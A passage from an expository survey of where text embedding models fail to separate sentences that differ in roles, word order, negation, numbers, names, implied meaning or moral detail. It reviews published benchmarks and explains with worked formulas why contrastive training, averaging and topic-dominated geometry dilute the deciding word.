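On ordinary pairs, averaging word vectors does nearly as well as the neural encoders, so these pairs hardly test sentence structure. On the adversarial pairs, Sentence-BERT and OpenAI's embeddings are only weakly related to human judgment. DefSent, which was trained to match words with their dictionary definitions, does better, but Fodor and colleagues could not explain why that training should help.

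The last method in the table compares two sentences role by role instead of using a single embedding for each. A parser labels the verb, the agent, the patient and other roles, and the program takes a weighted average of the similarities between matching roles. Although the method uses simple word vectors that ignore context, it does about equally well on both sets of pairs. However, Fodor and colleagues corrected some of the parser's output by hand, and they designed the method for fairly simple sentences with one clause, while the sentences about Lee and Sam have two.

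Role swaps are only part of the reason for the low correlations. The adversarial pairs include 914 swaps, some of which exchange a verb with a noun rather than two participants, and 679 pairs that add details. A model's correlation can fall because it scores the swaps too high or the more detailed versions too low. When Fodor and colleagues compared the kinds of pairs separately, human ratings fell steadily as more elements changed places, while most encoders' scores changed relatively little.

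People rank a more detailed account of the same event as more similar to the original description than a version with the roles swapped. A search for precedents needs to rank them the same way, because two people describing the same kind of dispute rarely include the same details.

### Where the information is lost

The network's vectors might not contain information about roles, or they might contain it but it has little influence on the final score. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for this information in BERT's contextual token vectors. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was the subject or object of its verb.

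In "The chef chopped the onion", word meaning is enough to identify the subject, because chefs chop things and onions don't. So Papadimitriou and colleagues also used sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", made by swapping the subject and object of real sentences. The classifier's answers mostly followed word meaning in the early layers, but in the later layers it correctly labelled the same noun as an object in the original sentence and as a subject in the swapped one.

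Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers on sentences in which words had moved by at most two places. Accuracy then fell close to chance for nouns in unexpected roles, so a noun's rough position in the sentence was not enough to explain the earlier result. The token vectors from BERT's later layers thus reflect the grammar of the sentence as well as its words.

This means that BERT has the information before pooling. Averaging the token vectors could cause some of the loss, because a mean can preserve the names and the roles without preserving which name goes with which role. It can't be the only cause, though. Jina AI, which develops embedding models, compared "Berlin is the capital of Germany" with the scrambled "the Germany Berlin is capital of". It measured a cosine of 0.93 both for its own jina-embeddings-v3, which averages token vectors, and for bge-base-en-v1.5,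 which uses the vector of a special first token instead.

Jina AI suspects that contrastive training weakens the language model's earlier knowledge of sentence structure. This fits the result of Dasgupta and colleagues, whose network learned the order of comparisons once its training examples required it. But Jina AI did not compare the same model before and after contrastive training, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

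Ordinary language models already have some of this weakness. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested for subject and object, which are not the same as agent and patient. In "Imogen is loved by Lilly", Imogen is the subject but Lilly does the loving. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by varying syntax and role assignment in sentence pairs. In four language models, the similarity of two sentence representations followed their syntax and did not reflect whether the agent and patient were the same, whereas human similarity judgments did.

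That pattern would also explain the triplets about Lilly and Imogen. A score that follows syntax puts the swap closer to the original sentence because the swap keeps its syntax, even though only the passive keeps the roles.

Denning and colleagues found little evidence that any subset of the models' hidden units encoded agent and patient roles. They did find this information in some attention heads, the components that control how much each token's vector takes from the others. The models can therefore extract the roles, but this information only weakly influences the representation of the whole sentence.

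Even a small difference between two vectors can determine a model's output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words such as "bank" through three language models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters. The vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together in the late ones, but the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. When Scott and colleagues moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, the predictions changed to match the sentence it came from.

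Their main experiments are about word senses, and roles may behave differently. But the result offers one way to reconcile Ettinger's findings with the embedding tests. A language model may use a distinction to predict words even if that distinction barely changes the cosine similarity, which is computed over the whole vector.

### Scrambled sentences are a different test

Many studies of word order shuffle a sentence's words and check whether the embedding changes. Shuffling usually produces nonsense, such as "the Germany Berlin is capital of", whereas a role swap produces a grammatical sentence that makes a different claim. An encoder can be good at detecting shuffled words but bad at detecting swapped roles.

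SkipThought is the clearest example of a model whose embeddings change a lot when a sentence is scrambled but little when its roles are swapped. Zhu and colleagues also scrambled sentences by exchanging the parts before and after a chosen word, as in "concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on". SkipThought scored the properly worded equivalent higher than the scrambled version in 99.84% of cases. Its average cosine between a sentence and its scrambled version was 0.40, compared with 0.96 between a sentence and its role swap.

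Jina AI's own scores for jina-embeddings-v3 show the same pattern, with a much smaller gap. The scrambled sentence about Berlin had a cosine of 0.9295 with the original. "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" had a cosine of 0.9884, although the flights go in opposite directions. A likely reason is that swapping two names leaves each in an ordinary position with much the same kinds of words around it, while scrambling changes which words are near each other.

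Embeddings also change more when more words are reordered. Jina AI shuffled the words in 180 artificial sentences and found that the embeddings of longer sentences moved further. For jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, the average cosine similarity between the original and shuffled versions fell from 0.970 for three-token sentences to 0.927 for 30-token sentences. For bge-base-en-v1.5, it fell from 0.929 to 0.877. Larger BGE models, up to 335 million parameters, were only slightly more sensitive to shuffling than small ones.

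Mahajan and colleagues set a stricter standard that required a paraphrase to score higher than a jumbled sentence by a clear margin. All five encoders they tested failed, which is a real weakness. Jumbled sentences are rare in practice, but a store of past judgments could easily hold two cases with the roles swapped, one in which a parent hit someone who had made a threat and another in which the person who made the threat hit the parent.

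### Before and after

The order of events can decide a case too. In "Lee hit Sam after Sam threatened Lee's child", the threat comes first and may partly excuse the blow. Replacing "after" with "before" removes that excuse. Rearranging the same words can also change the order of events. "Omar paid before he left the shop" describes a purchase, while "Omar left the shop before he paid" may describe a theft.

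Jina AI published scores for several such reversals. These are again the developer's own figures, for one of its models and one competitor:

| Pair | jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | bge-base-en-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner before the movie / the movie before dinner | 0.9833 | 0.9683 |
| Coffee better than tea / tea better than coffee | 0.9457 | 0.9723 |

Each row is a single example, and the page gives no cosine for a paraphrase of either sentence, so the figures show that the embeddings are close but not that they fail the minimal-pair test. The models are also old. Abrishamchian and colleagues had already used a newer, fifth-generation Jina model for their contradictions.

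A fair test of event order is easy to build from the first pair. The original sentence is "She ate dinner before watching the movie". "She watched the movie after eating dinner" means the same and differs from the reversed sentence only in using "after" instead of "before". Since the two candidates share almost all their wording, an encoder could not pass by counting words in common with the original. It would have to use the meanings of "before" and "after" to place the "after" version closer to the original.

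## Numbers, names, consent and intent

Many details besides negation and role reversal can settle a case, including a single number. Someone who repays 90% of a loan has kept most of a promise, while someone who repays 9% has broken it. A contract signed at 19 normally binds the signer, but one signed at 15 often does not.

### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built a test called EmbedNum-1K from questions that people in the financial industry had put to a database. Each of its 1,000 items has a question and two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Investor Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. A model gets the item right if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the questions ask for a value above a threshold and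 the other half for one below it, so a model that always prefers the larger number would also score 50%.

Deng and colleagues made 17 more versions of the test with the numbers in other formats. Across all 18 versions, 13 embedding models averaged 54%. Those built on large language models averaged 56%, and the smaller encoders 51%. The results varied a lot with the format:

| Example of the format | Average of 13 models | Best model |
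|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| 77 | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| 719 | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

The best models clearly make some use of short numbers, including round ones such as 80, where the top score was 61.9%. On all other whole numbers with two or more digits, no model scored above 56%. This may be partly because models split long numbers into several tokens, so that "1,100" becomes "1", a comma and "100". Writing the numbers as words avoids this but helped most models only slightly.

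This is a stricter test than Cao's comparison of denials and paraphrases because the two answers differ only in the number, so shared wording can't explain the low scores. The models also did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, possibly because they favour larger numbers whatever the question asks.

The surrounding text further weakens the effect of a number. Deng and colleagues put every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and embedded the results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had embeddings with cosine similarities close to 1, while the embeddings of the bare numbers were further apart. This is not a fault in itself, since holdings of 500 and 501 are nearly the same. However, most models also answered more accurately when the questions and answers contained little besides the numbers, which is stronger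 evidence of a problem. A number in a long case description probably has even less influence.

It is less clear whether the number is missing from the embedding or merely has little effect on the cosine. Deng and colleagues trained a linear regression to recover the number from the answer's embedding, and concluded that this worked better for the small encoders than for the large models. They measured the fit with adjusted R²:

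$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases and $p$ the number of dimensions in the embedding. The measure should not exceed 1, but all 13 reported values do. This happens when the embedding has more dimensions than there are test cases, which makes the last denominator negative. For a given number of dimensions, a higher value then means a worse fit, so the figures don't support the conclusion.

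### Names of things

A name can also change how an action should be judged. Giving a feverish child paracetamol follows ordinary advice, but giving aspirin carries a risk that doctors warn against.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, tested whether embeddings capture the things and events that a short text mentions. Their collection, CapRetrieval, has 404 short queries, such as "fried chicken", and 3,024 image captions averaging 31 tokens. Annotators judged every query against every caption, so a model is not penalized for finding a good caption that nobody had labelled. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant captions are near the top of the first ten results.

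Eleven encoders scored between 76.3 and 86.6 on the original Chinese version, compared with 66.5 for BM25, a word-matching formula. People scored 97.8 on a tenth of the collection. Model size did not reliably predict the score. A GTE model with 0.1 billion parameters did better than one with 1.5 billion, though the version with seven billion had the best score.

Some mistakes came from matching only half of the query. "Purple flower" brought up captions about purple butterflies. For "shoe", a caption about a cardboard box with a symbol warning people not to step on it ranked above captions that mentioned shoes. BM25 also found captions containing the exact words of the query that encoders missed. It outscored one small encoder on 40% of queries for a single thing, person or place, and lost to it on 28%. The encoder was much better than BM25 when the query described an event or included conditions.

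These queries consist almost entirely of the detail being matched. A search for precedents starts from a whole case, where the drug's name is one detail among many, so the name probably affects the ranking less. Xu and colleagues improved the matching of details with further training, but this made the model somewhat worse at capturing what a text is mainly about.

Embeddings can also react to differences that don't matter. In *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*, Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on texts that mention money. They use "syntax gap" to mean that models fail to match a currency's name with its symbol and its abbreviation. The models also linked some currencies more strongly than others with stories of poverty or risk, and replacing one currency with another could reverse a prediction of whether a borrower would default. A change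 of currency can matter, since 1,000 yen is worth far less than 1,000 dollars, but the choice between "dollars" and "$" should not affect which past case looks most similar.

### Meaning that the text only implies

People often refuse, threaten or admit something without saying so directly. If Jon asks Maya whether he can film her and she answers, "I'd rather keep today private", most readers will understand that she has refused, even though her answer doesn't contain "no" or "refuse".

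Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared embedding models on seven collections that require this kind of interpretation. Some concern what a speaker implies or takes for granted, one the speaker's stance, and others hidden hostility or political slant. The baseline counts the tokens in a text. The table shows accuracy on five of the collections and the average over all seven. The best model differs from row to row.

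| Task | Token counts | Best smaller encoder | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning of a remark | 56.5% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
| Speaker's stance | 73.4% | 76.7% | 83.7% |
| Implicit hate speech | 59.6% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Social bias | 80.7% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Political bias | 41.6% | 54.4% | 71.5% |
| Average of seven | 62.2% | 69.8% | 75.2% |

The same kinds of model gained far more over token counts on ordinary classification tasks, which depend more on what a text says openly. Sun and colleagues conclude that modern embeddings are only marginally better than counting words when meaning is implicit. That conclusion fits implicit hate speech and social bias fairly well, but it is too strong for the implied meaning of remarks or for political bias, where the best models gained 24 and 30 percentage points. Comparing gains is also imprecise, because a baseline that already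 scores 80.7% leaves less room for improvement.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models do well where a particular wording tends to carry a particular implication. If so, an encoder may recognise a conventional way of declining a request but miss a refusal that depends on what the two people said earlier.

Sun and colleagues argue against keeping embeddings simple and leaving interpretation to a language model, because the embedding often determines which texts the language model reads. If the search leaves out the precedent with the indirect refusal, no later step can take it into account.

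### Moral cases that differ in one detail

Researchers have built several collections of near-identical moral cases with different verdicts to test the judgment of language models. The same cases would also make good tests of embeddings.

The Justice part of ETHICS is the closest to a set of minimal pairs. ETHICS is a collection of more than 130,000 examples from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers wrote groups of four short claims that differed only slightly in wording, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Other workers then relabelled the claims, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped those on which people disagreed. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reproduces a group in which the speaker expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Her reason is reasonable if it is their anniversary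 or her birthday, and unreasonable if it is that his brother has died or that she has cheated on him.

A model must label all four claims correctly to get credit for a group, so guessing succeeds only $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the time. An embedding test could use the same groups by checking whether the anniversary claim lies closer to the birthday claim than to the one about cheating. The comparison would be fair because all four claims share most of their words.

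Some of the Justice examples test impartiality, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that superficial properties, such as a job applicant's red hair, should have no influence. Applying the principle requires comparing cases only on the relevant facts. Cosine similarity can also reflect irrelevant ones, so the embeddings of two applications from red-haired people could lie close together partly because both mention red hair.

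*An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) used embeddings with the Justice groups to select worked examples for GPT-4's prompt. It chose them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from ada-002, an older OpenAI model, and this improved GPT-4's answers significantly. Similar examples can therefore help a capable model even on cases that depend on small details. The result doesn't show whether the embeddings of reasonable and unreasonable claims differ, because GPT-4 also had the examples' text and labels in its prompt.

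*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) keeps more of the background fixed. It contains 12,000 stories of seven sentences each. Three sentences give a norm, a situation and what the main character wants. The other four describe a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on her leash for an hour or let her run free, which breaks the norm about keeping pets on a leash. Each story therefore yields two five-sentence cases with the same first three sentences.

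Emelin and colleagues made a separate test set of the stories whose two actions differed by the fewest character edits. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer model, to say whether an action was moral. It was right 80% of the time when it saw only the action, 87% when it also saw the norm, and 90% when it saw the situation and intention as well. The text thus contains enough information for a model trained on this task to tell most of the pairs apart. Accuracy reached 99% when the model also saw the consequences, but mainly because moral actions tended to end happily and immoral ones badly.

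Comparing the embeddings of the two actions alone would show whether they reflect the leash. Comparing the embeddings of the two five-sentence stories would show how much of that difference remains when the shared background is added. Emelin and colleagues used Sentence-BERT embeddings only to group similar norms, not to compare the actions.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases about when people may break a rule. The cases involve cutting in line, interfering with someone's property and jumping into a pool in a way that a camp forbids. Each case includes the share of people who would allow the exception. For example, 4.65% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front of an airport line, but 88.37% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting.

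The 54 property cases are especially similar, using just 62 different words between them. In each, a stranger asks Hank to do something to his neighbour's property without permission. The cases vary the damage and what the stranger threatens or offers, with payments ranging from $100 to $1 million. For $100, 3.33% of people would let Hank break all the neighbour's windows. If the stranger will otherwise kill Hank's son, 86.67% would let Hank paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter. A search among these cases would have to distinguish them by sums of money and a few words about the damage, and the EmbedNum-1K results give little reason to expect it to do so reliably. Permission is missing in every case, so the cases can't show how an embedding responds to consent.

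Contextual MoralChoice changes the circumstances of a dilemma but keeps the available actions the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. In one, criminals have taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that the killing could prevent further deaths, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

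In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, all three variations made people more willing to break the rule. The table compares these shifts with the average length of the descriptions.

| Version | Average length | Increase in people choosing to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 36.5 words | – |
| Benefits stated | 46.4 words | 8.3 percentage points |
| Suffering described | 49.0 words | 10.5 percentage points |
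| Someone close affected | 38.0 words | 12.2 percentage points |

Changing the relationship adds the fewest words but shifts people's judgments the most. An encoder that responds mainly to the amount of new wording would treat it as the smallest change. The length comparison is rough because not every dilemma has all three variations. The shifts in judgment are also much smaller than the reversals in ETHICS, so a high similarity between the base version and a variation would be reasonable for most of these cases.

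Before writing the variations, Sauter and Schirmer reworded the original dilemmas to make them neutral. They used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to check that this had preserved the meaning. The reworded descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with their originals, compared with 0.27 for randomly matched descriptions. The 0.90 therefore measures the effect of the rewording, which was supposed to change nothing important, and not the effect of the variations.

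This check is weak because Frias's reversed instruction about the study drug scored even higher, though with a different encoder. A score of 0.90 shows that the two versions are about the same dilemma, but not that every deciding fact is unchanged. Some of the rewording also removed family ties so that the variations could add them back, and those ties are among the facts that change people's judgments.

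Sauter and Schirmer also list average similarities of 0.23 to 0.30 for the descriptions in the base set and in each set of variations. These are close to the 0.27 for random pairs, so they appear to be averages over different dilemmas within one set. They don't measure how far "your family" moves the embedding of the hostage case.

### Consent, age, accident and purpose

The experiments on negation, numbers and implied meaning allow some predictions, with varying confidence, about the facts that moral judgments most often depend on, but they don't isolate those facts.

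Conclusions about consent are safest when the text states it with a negation, because Cao tested sentences like "Maya did not agree to be filmed." "Maya refused to be filmed" replaces "agreed" with a word of opposite meaning, as in the antonym test by Li and colleagues. Encoders made errors on both tests, so it is reasonable to expect errors on descriptions of consent too, though not necessarily at the same rates.

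Consent also has limits that a single word does not show. Someone may agree to a photograph but not to its publication, or agree and later change their mind. An encoder could score perfectly on a test that only swaps "agreed" and "refused" and still fail to distinguish such cases.

The closest evidence on age is the 52.5% average on two-digit numbers, but that figure comes from matching answers to financial questions, which is different from comparing two cases. In cases, words such as "child" or "schoolgirl" may also help the encoder when the number does not.

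Even if an encoder represented every age exactly, with similar ages close together, a case about a 17-year-old would lie nearer to one about an 18-year-old than to one about a 12-year-old. Under a rule with a cutoff at 18, however, the 17-year-old belongs with the 12-year-old. In a case about retirement savings, the same one-year difference would not matter. A fixed similarity score cannot reflect which cutoff applies unless the rest of the text indicates it.

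Embeddings' ability to distinguish accident from purpose is the least certain. "Omar broke his neighbour's window by accident" and "on purpose" differ in a phrase that is neither a negation nor a number. The nearest comparison is again with antonyms, but Li and colleagues replaced single words, and these phrases may behave differently. Real accounts often leave the intention implicit. One neighbour might write that Omar had been practising his golf swing, and another that he had waited until the street was empty. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that large encoders would detect some of these hints and smaller ones fewer.

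Sauter and Schirmer note in their review of moral psychology that people judge intentional harm more harshly than accidental harm, but their own variations leave intention unchanged. Intention deserves its own test, which could use the same design as Frias's balanced collection. Each accident would have one variant that keeps it accidental and another that makes it deliberate, with the same amount of wording changed in both. If the deliberate variant still scored as more similar to the original, the encoder would be giving intention too little weight.

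### An embedding trained on moral values

Schramowski and colleagues found a direction in the embeddings of off-the-shelf sentence encoders that roughly separates things people should do from things they shouldn't. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) later asked whether such embeddings also separate different moral values, such as fairness and loyalty, or whether this takes special training.

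Park and colleagues used about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as the MeToo movement, a hurricane and a presidential election. Between three and eight annotators had labelled each tweet with values from moral foundations theory, which describes morality through five pairs of a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. They trained SimCSE on 5,304 triples of these tweets. Training moved the embeddings of two tweets with the same labels closer together and pushed away the embedding of a third, which had the opposite label or one from another pair.

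Before this training, two tweets about fairness had an average cosine of 0.30, and a tweet about fairness and one about cheating had an average of 0.18. Afterwards the averages were 0.78 and 0.35, so the gap grew from 0.12 to 0.43. These figures come from the training tweets, but the pattern was similar on tweets that Park and colleagues had left out of training.

Park and colleagues also tested the embeddings on a separate dictionary of moral words. A program sorted the words into ten clusters without using their labels, and the researchers calculated the share of words that belonged to the most common value in their cluster. It was 56% with the off-the-shelf model and 71% with the trained one. Further training on the same tweets without the labels lowered it to 45%, so the improvement came from the human labels rather than from additional exposure to moral language.

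The trained embedding still reflected some of the subject matter. Tweets about care and purity were unexpectedly close together, and many in both groups contained the word "god", especially those about hurricane relief. Tweets about betrayal and subversion were also close, and the words "Obama" and "protest" were common to both. Annotators had often disagreed about the labels, and Park and colleagues used the majority label.

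A value label records which moral concern a text expresses, not who was right. Both versions of the diary story involve Ana's privacy, and both versions of the window story involve harm to a neighbour's property. An embedding that sorts texts by value could therefore place the two versions of each story close together and still work as intended. Training it to separate cases by verdict would require pairs that raise the same concern but received different verdicts, such as the claims about dinner in ETHICS.

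## Why the deciding word moves the vector so little

Encoders that barely separate a case from its opposite fail for different reasons. Training does little to make them sensitive to a "not", averaging dilutes the effect of a single changed word, and most of a text's vector reflects its subject. Some researchers also argue that the geometry of the embedding space makes the failure unavoidable, even with better training.

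### Training examples that seldom need the "not"

As Shah and colleagues pointed out, a model learns only the distinctions that its training requires, and ordinary batches rarely require it to detect a negation. Suppose a batch holds 32 pairs, one of which is the diary story with its paraphrase. The other 31 texts are about football, tax law or gardening. The model can reject all of them because they don't mention a diary, without taking the word "not" into account.

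The contrastive loss shows how little the model has left to learn from such a batch. Let the paraphrase have a cosine of 0.8 with the story, let each unrelated text have a cosine of 0.1, and set the temperature to 0.05. The loss for the story is then

$$\log\left(1 + 31\,e^{(0.1-0.8)/0.05}\right) \approx 0.00003$$

The loss is almost zero even if the model gives the story's denial a cosine of 0.9, ranking it above the paraphrase, because the denial isn't in the batch and its score doesn't enter the formula. If the developers add the denial as a hard negative, it adds a term of $e^{(0.9-0.8)/0.05}$, or about 7.4, and the loss rises to 2.1.

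Training of this kind also affects which words a model relies on. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured how much each word in a sentence contributes to the embedding. They compared this with the word's information gain:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot)\big)$$

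Here $P(\cdot)$ is the overall frequency distribution of words, and $P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot \mid w)$ is their distribution in sentences that contain $w$. The gain is large if seeing $w$ reveals a lot about the other words in the sentence. It is larger for "guitar", which tends to appear in sentences about music, than for "the", which appears in sentences on any topic.

Contrastive training should favour words with a high gain. If a sentence contains "guitar", its positive probably contains other words about music, while a random negative can be about anything, so "guitar" helps tell the two apart. "Not" occurs in sentences on every subject, so its gain should be low, although Kurita and colleagues don't report a figure for it.

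In their experiments, information gain explained none of the variation in word contributions for BERT when they used the vector of its special first token. After unsupervised SimCSE training, it explained 32.4%. The figure for MPNet, another language model, rose from 0.6% to 21.6% after the training that produced all-mpnet-base-v2. Sentence-BERT showed no increase over averaged BERT vectors. In the example sentences, nouns such as "guitar" and "horse" gained influence, and "is" lost some.

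These percentages leave most of the variation unexplained, and Kurita and colleagues did not test search models. Their results also suggest that training with a few hard negatives may not change the pattern much. Supervised SimCSE is trained with false statements as hard negatives, yet information gain explained 30.8% of the variation in its word contributions, nearly as much as in the unsupervised version.

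Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how much the loss rewards a model for noticing a swap. The setting is CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space, and the swaps exchange attributes, as in "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". Researchers call the ability to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object binding. Lo takes any scoring method and replaces it with a version that ignores the pairing. If unrelated captions are easy to reject, this raises the loss by at most

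$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + \text{a very small term}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of negatives that are deliberate swaps and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a random negative happens to contain the same words. If one negative in 1,000 is a swap and accidental matches are negligible, a model gains at most about 0.0007 by learning the pairing. For comparison, a model that scored every caption equally would have a loss of 0.69.

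The bound holds for any architecture. A model with unlimited capacity that reached the exact minimum of the loss would still learn binding, but ordinary training stops well before that point, and a gain this small is easy to miss. Lo's theorem covers only captions that contain the same words, so it doesn't apply directly to an added "not". The reasoning seems to carry over, because a random negative is as unlikely to be a sentence's denial as it is to be the sentence with its words swapped.

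### What averaging does to one changed word

Even a model that gives the deciding word a distinctive token vector can lose most of the difference when it pools. Take a text of $n$ tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Replace one token with another whose vector is at right angles to all the rest. The two sums share $n-1$ vectors, and each sum has length $\sqrt{n}$, so

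$$\cos = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Dividing the sums by $n$ to get averages doesn't change the angle. The cosine is 0.90 for a text of 10 tokens, 0.99 for 100 and 0.997 for 300. Inserting a "not" instead of replacing a word gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which is even closer to 1.

The same arithmetic shows why a paraphrase can end up further away. Suppose it replaces $m$ of the $n$ tokens with synonyms, and each synonym's vector has a cosine of $s$ with the vector of the original token. The texts then have a cosine of

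$$1 - \frac{m(1-s)}{n}$$

With 10 synonyms in a text of 100 tokens and $s = 0.8$, the paraphrase scores 0.98, below the 0.99 for a text in which a single replaced word reverses the meaning. The paraphrase scores higher only if $m(1-s)$ is less than 1, meaning that its small changes add up to less than one complete replacement.

This formula is an idealisation because real contextual token vectors are not at right angles. They often share a large common component, which raises the cosine. A "not" can also change the vectors of the words around it, which can lower the cosine. The formula therefore shows how dilution works but doesn't predict the cosine of a real pair.

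Lo also analyses a more favourable case, in which the model combines each object with its attribute before averaging the resulting vectors. In a scene with $k$ objects, replacing one object or attribute lowers the cosine by about $1/k$. Swapping two attributes lowers it by about $2/k$, because two of the combined vectors change. In Lo's simulations with eight objects, a swap lowered the cosine by 0.249, against a predicted 0.25. Averaging can therefore preserve who did what if the vectors being averaged already encode it, although the difference shrinks as the text gets longer.

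The drop in cosine shrinks faster when descriptions are nested. Lo considers codes that build a whole from parts, which are themselves built from smaller parts. With $D$ levels that each combine $b$ parts, swapping two of the smallest parts lowers the cosine by $2/b^D$. For two parts per level and five levels, the drop is only 0.06. This may apply to sentences such as "Maya said that her sister had promised not to tell Jon", where the "not" sits inside two other clauses. However, the formula describes codes built this way, and a transformer may represent nested clauses differently.

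As Jina AI's scrambled sentence showed, averaging can't be the whole explanation.

### How much of the vector is about the topic

A simpler description ignores how the model arrives at its vector and asks how it divides the vector's length. Suppose 95% of the squared length represents the topic and 5% represents polarity, meaning whether the text affirms or denies. With $t$ and $p$ as perpendicular unit vectors for topic and polarity, a sentence and its negation are

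$$v = \sqrt{0.95}\,t + \sqrt{0.05}\,p, \qquad v' = \sqrt{0.95}\,t - \sqrt{0.05}\,p$$

Their cosine is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, although the polarity part has turned right round.

A paraphrase keeps the polarity but shifts the topic part a little, because it uses different words. If the two topic parts have a cosine of $c$, the whole vectors have a cosine of $0.95c + 0.05$. For $c = 0.85$ this is 0.86, which is lower than the negation's 0.90. The paraphrase scores higher than the negation only when $c$ is above 0.895. If polarity made up 20% of the squared length instead of 5%, the negation would score 0.60 and the same paraphrase would score 0.88.

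The gte-base-en-v1.5 scores for Cao's polar bear headline (0.94 for the negation, 0.82 for the paraphrase) correspond to a polarity share of 3% and a topic cosine of 0.81. These numbers only restate the two scores in terms of the example, because no real encoder cleanly separates topic from polarity.

Measurements on models that embed text together with sounds or images support the idea that embeddings mostly reflect topic. In *The Sound of Absence*, changing a text's polarity moved its WAVE-7B embedding only 0.12 times as far as replacing the sound it mentions. In both WAVE-7B and CLAP, the negated sentence was also slightly closer to the affirmative one than to a true paraphrase.

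Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found the same imbalance in CLIP. The model is good at detecting objects. For a query such as "a dog", it scores an image with a dog above one without in 88% of comparisons. Yet "no dog" ranks the images in almost the same order as "a dog", with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across objects. When a query combines two objects, the score roughly follows the average of the scores for each object, whichever logical words connect them. Even "neither A nor B" tends to favour images that contain both.

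### The argument that geometry makes the failure inevitable

So far every cause has been a matter of degree, and a developer could reduce it with different data or a different way of pooling. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim. They set aside training and ask whether any arrangement of unit vectors could make cosine similarity behave correctly for images and captions. An ideal arrangement would have to meet four groups of conditions:

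| Condition | What it requires, with examples |
|---|---|
| Categories | An image of a car and a ball is closer to the text "car" than to the name of anything absent. Images of a red car and a black car are closer to each other than to an image of a ball. |
| Binding | An image of a red car and a black ball has a different vector from one of a black car and a red ball. An image of a red car is closer to the text "red" than an image of a black car is. |
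| Spatial relations | Images of the same objects in different positions have different vectors, and sharing a position makes images more similar. |
| Negation | "Not a chair" is less similar to "chair" than to any other text. An image of a chair is less similar to "not a chair" than to another text. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar than "chair" and "penguin". |

The argument starts with an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Its vector has to be close to those of $x$ and $y$ and far from those of all absent objects. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector that does this best, by maximising its similarity to the two present objects minus its similarity to the absent ones. Since the vectors of many unrelated objects roughly cancel out, the best position is the normalised sum:

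$$i(x,y) = \frac{i(x) + i(y)}{\|i(x) + i(y)\|}$$

Next they add attributes. The vector for an image of a red car should stay close to those for other cars while moving slightly towards "red", so they write it as mostly $i(\text{car})$ plus a small multiple of the text vector for "red". They do the same for a black ball and add the two vectors to represent a scene with both objects. A scene with a black car and a red ball has the same four terms in its sum, so both scenes get the same vector and the binding condition fails.

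For negation, they look for the vector that is as far as possible from an image of a chair and as close as possible to images of everything else. The answer is the exact opposite of the chair's vector. But if "not a chair" is the opposite of "chair" and "not a penguin" is the opposite of "penguin", the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-t_{\text{chair}})\cdot(-t_{\text{penguin}}) = t_{\text{chair}}\cdot t_{\text{penguin}}$$

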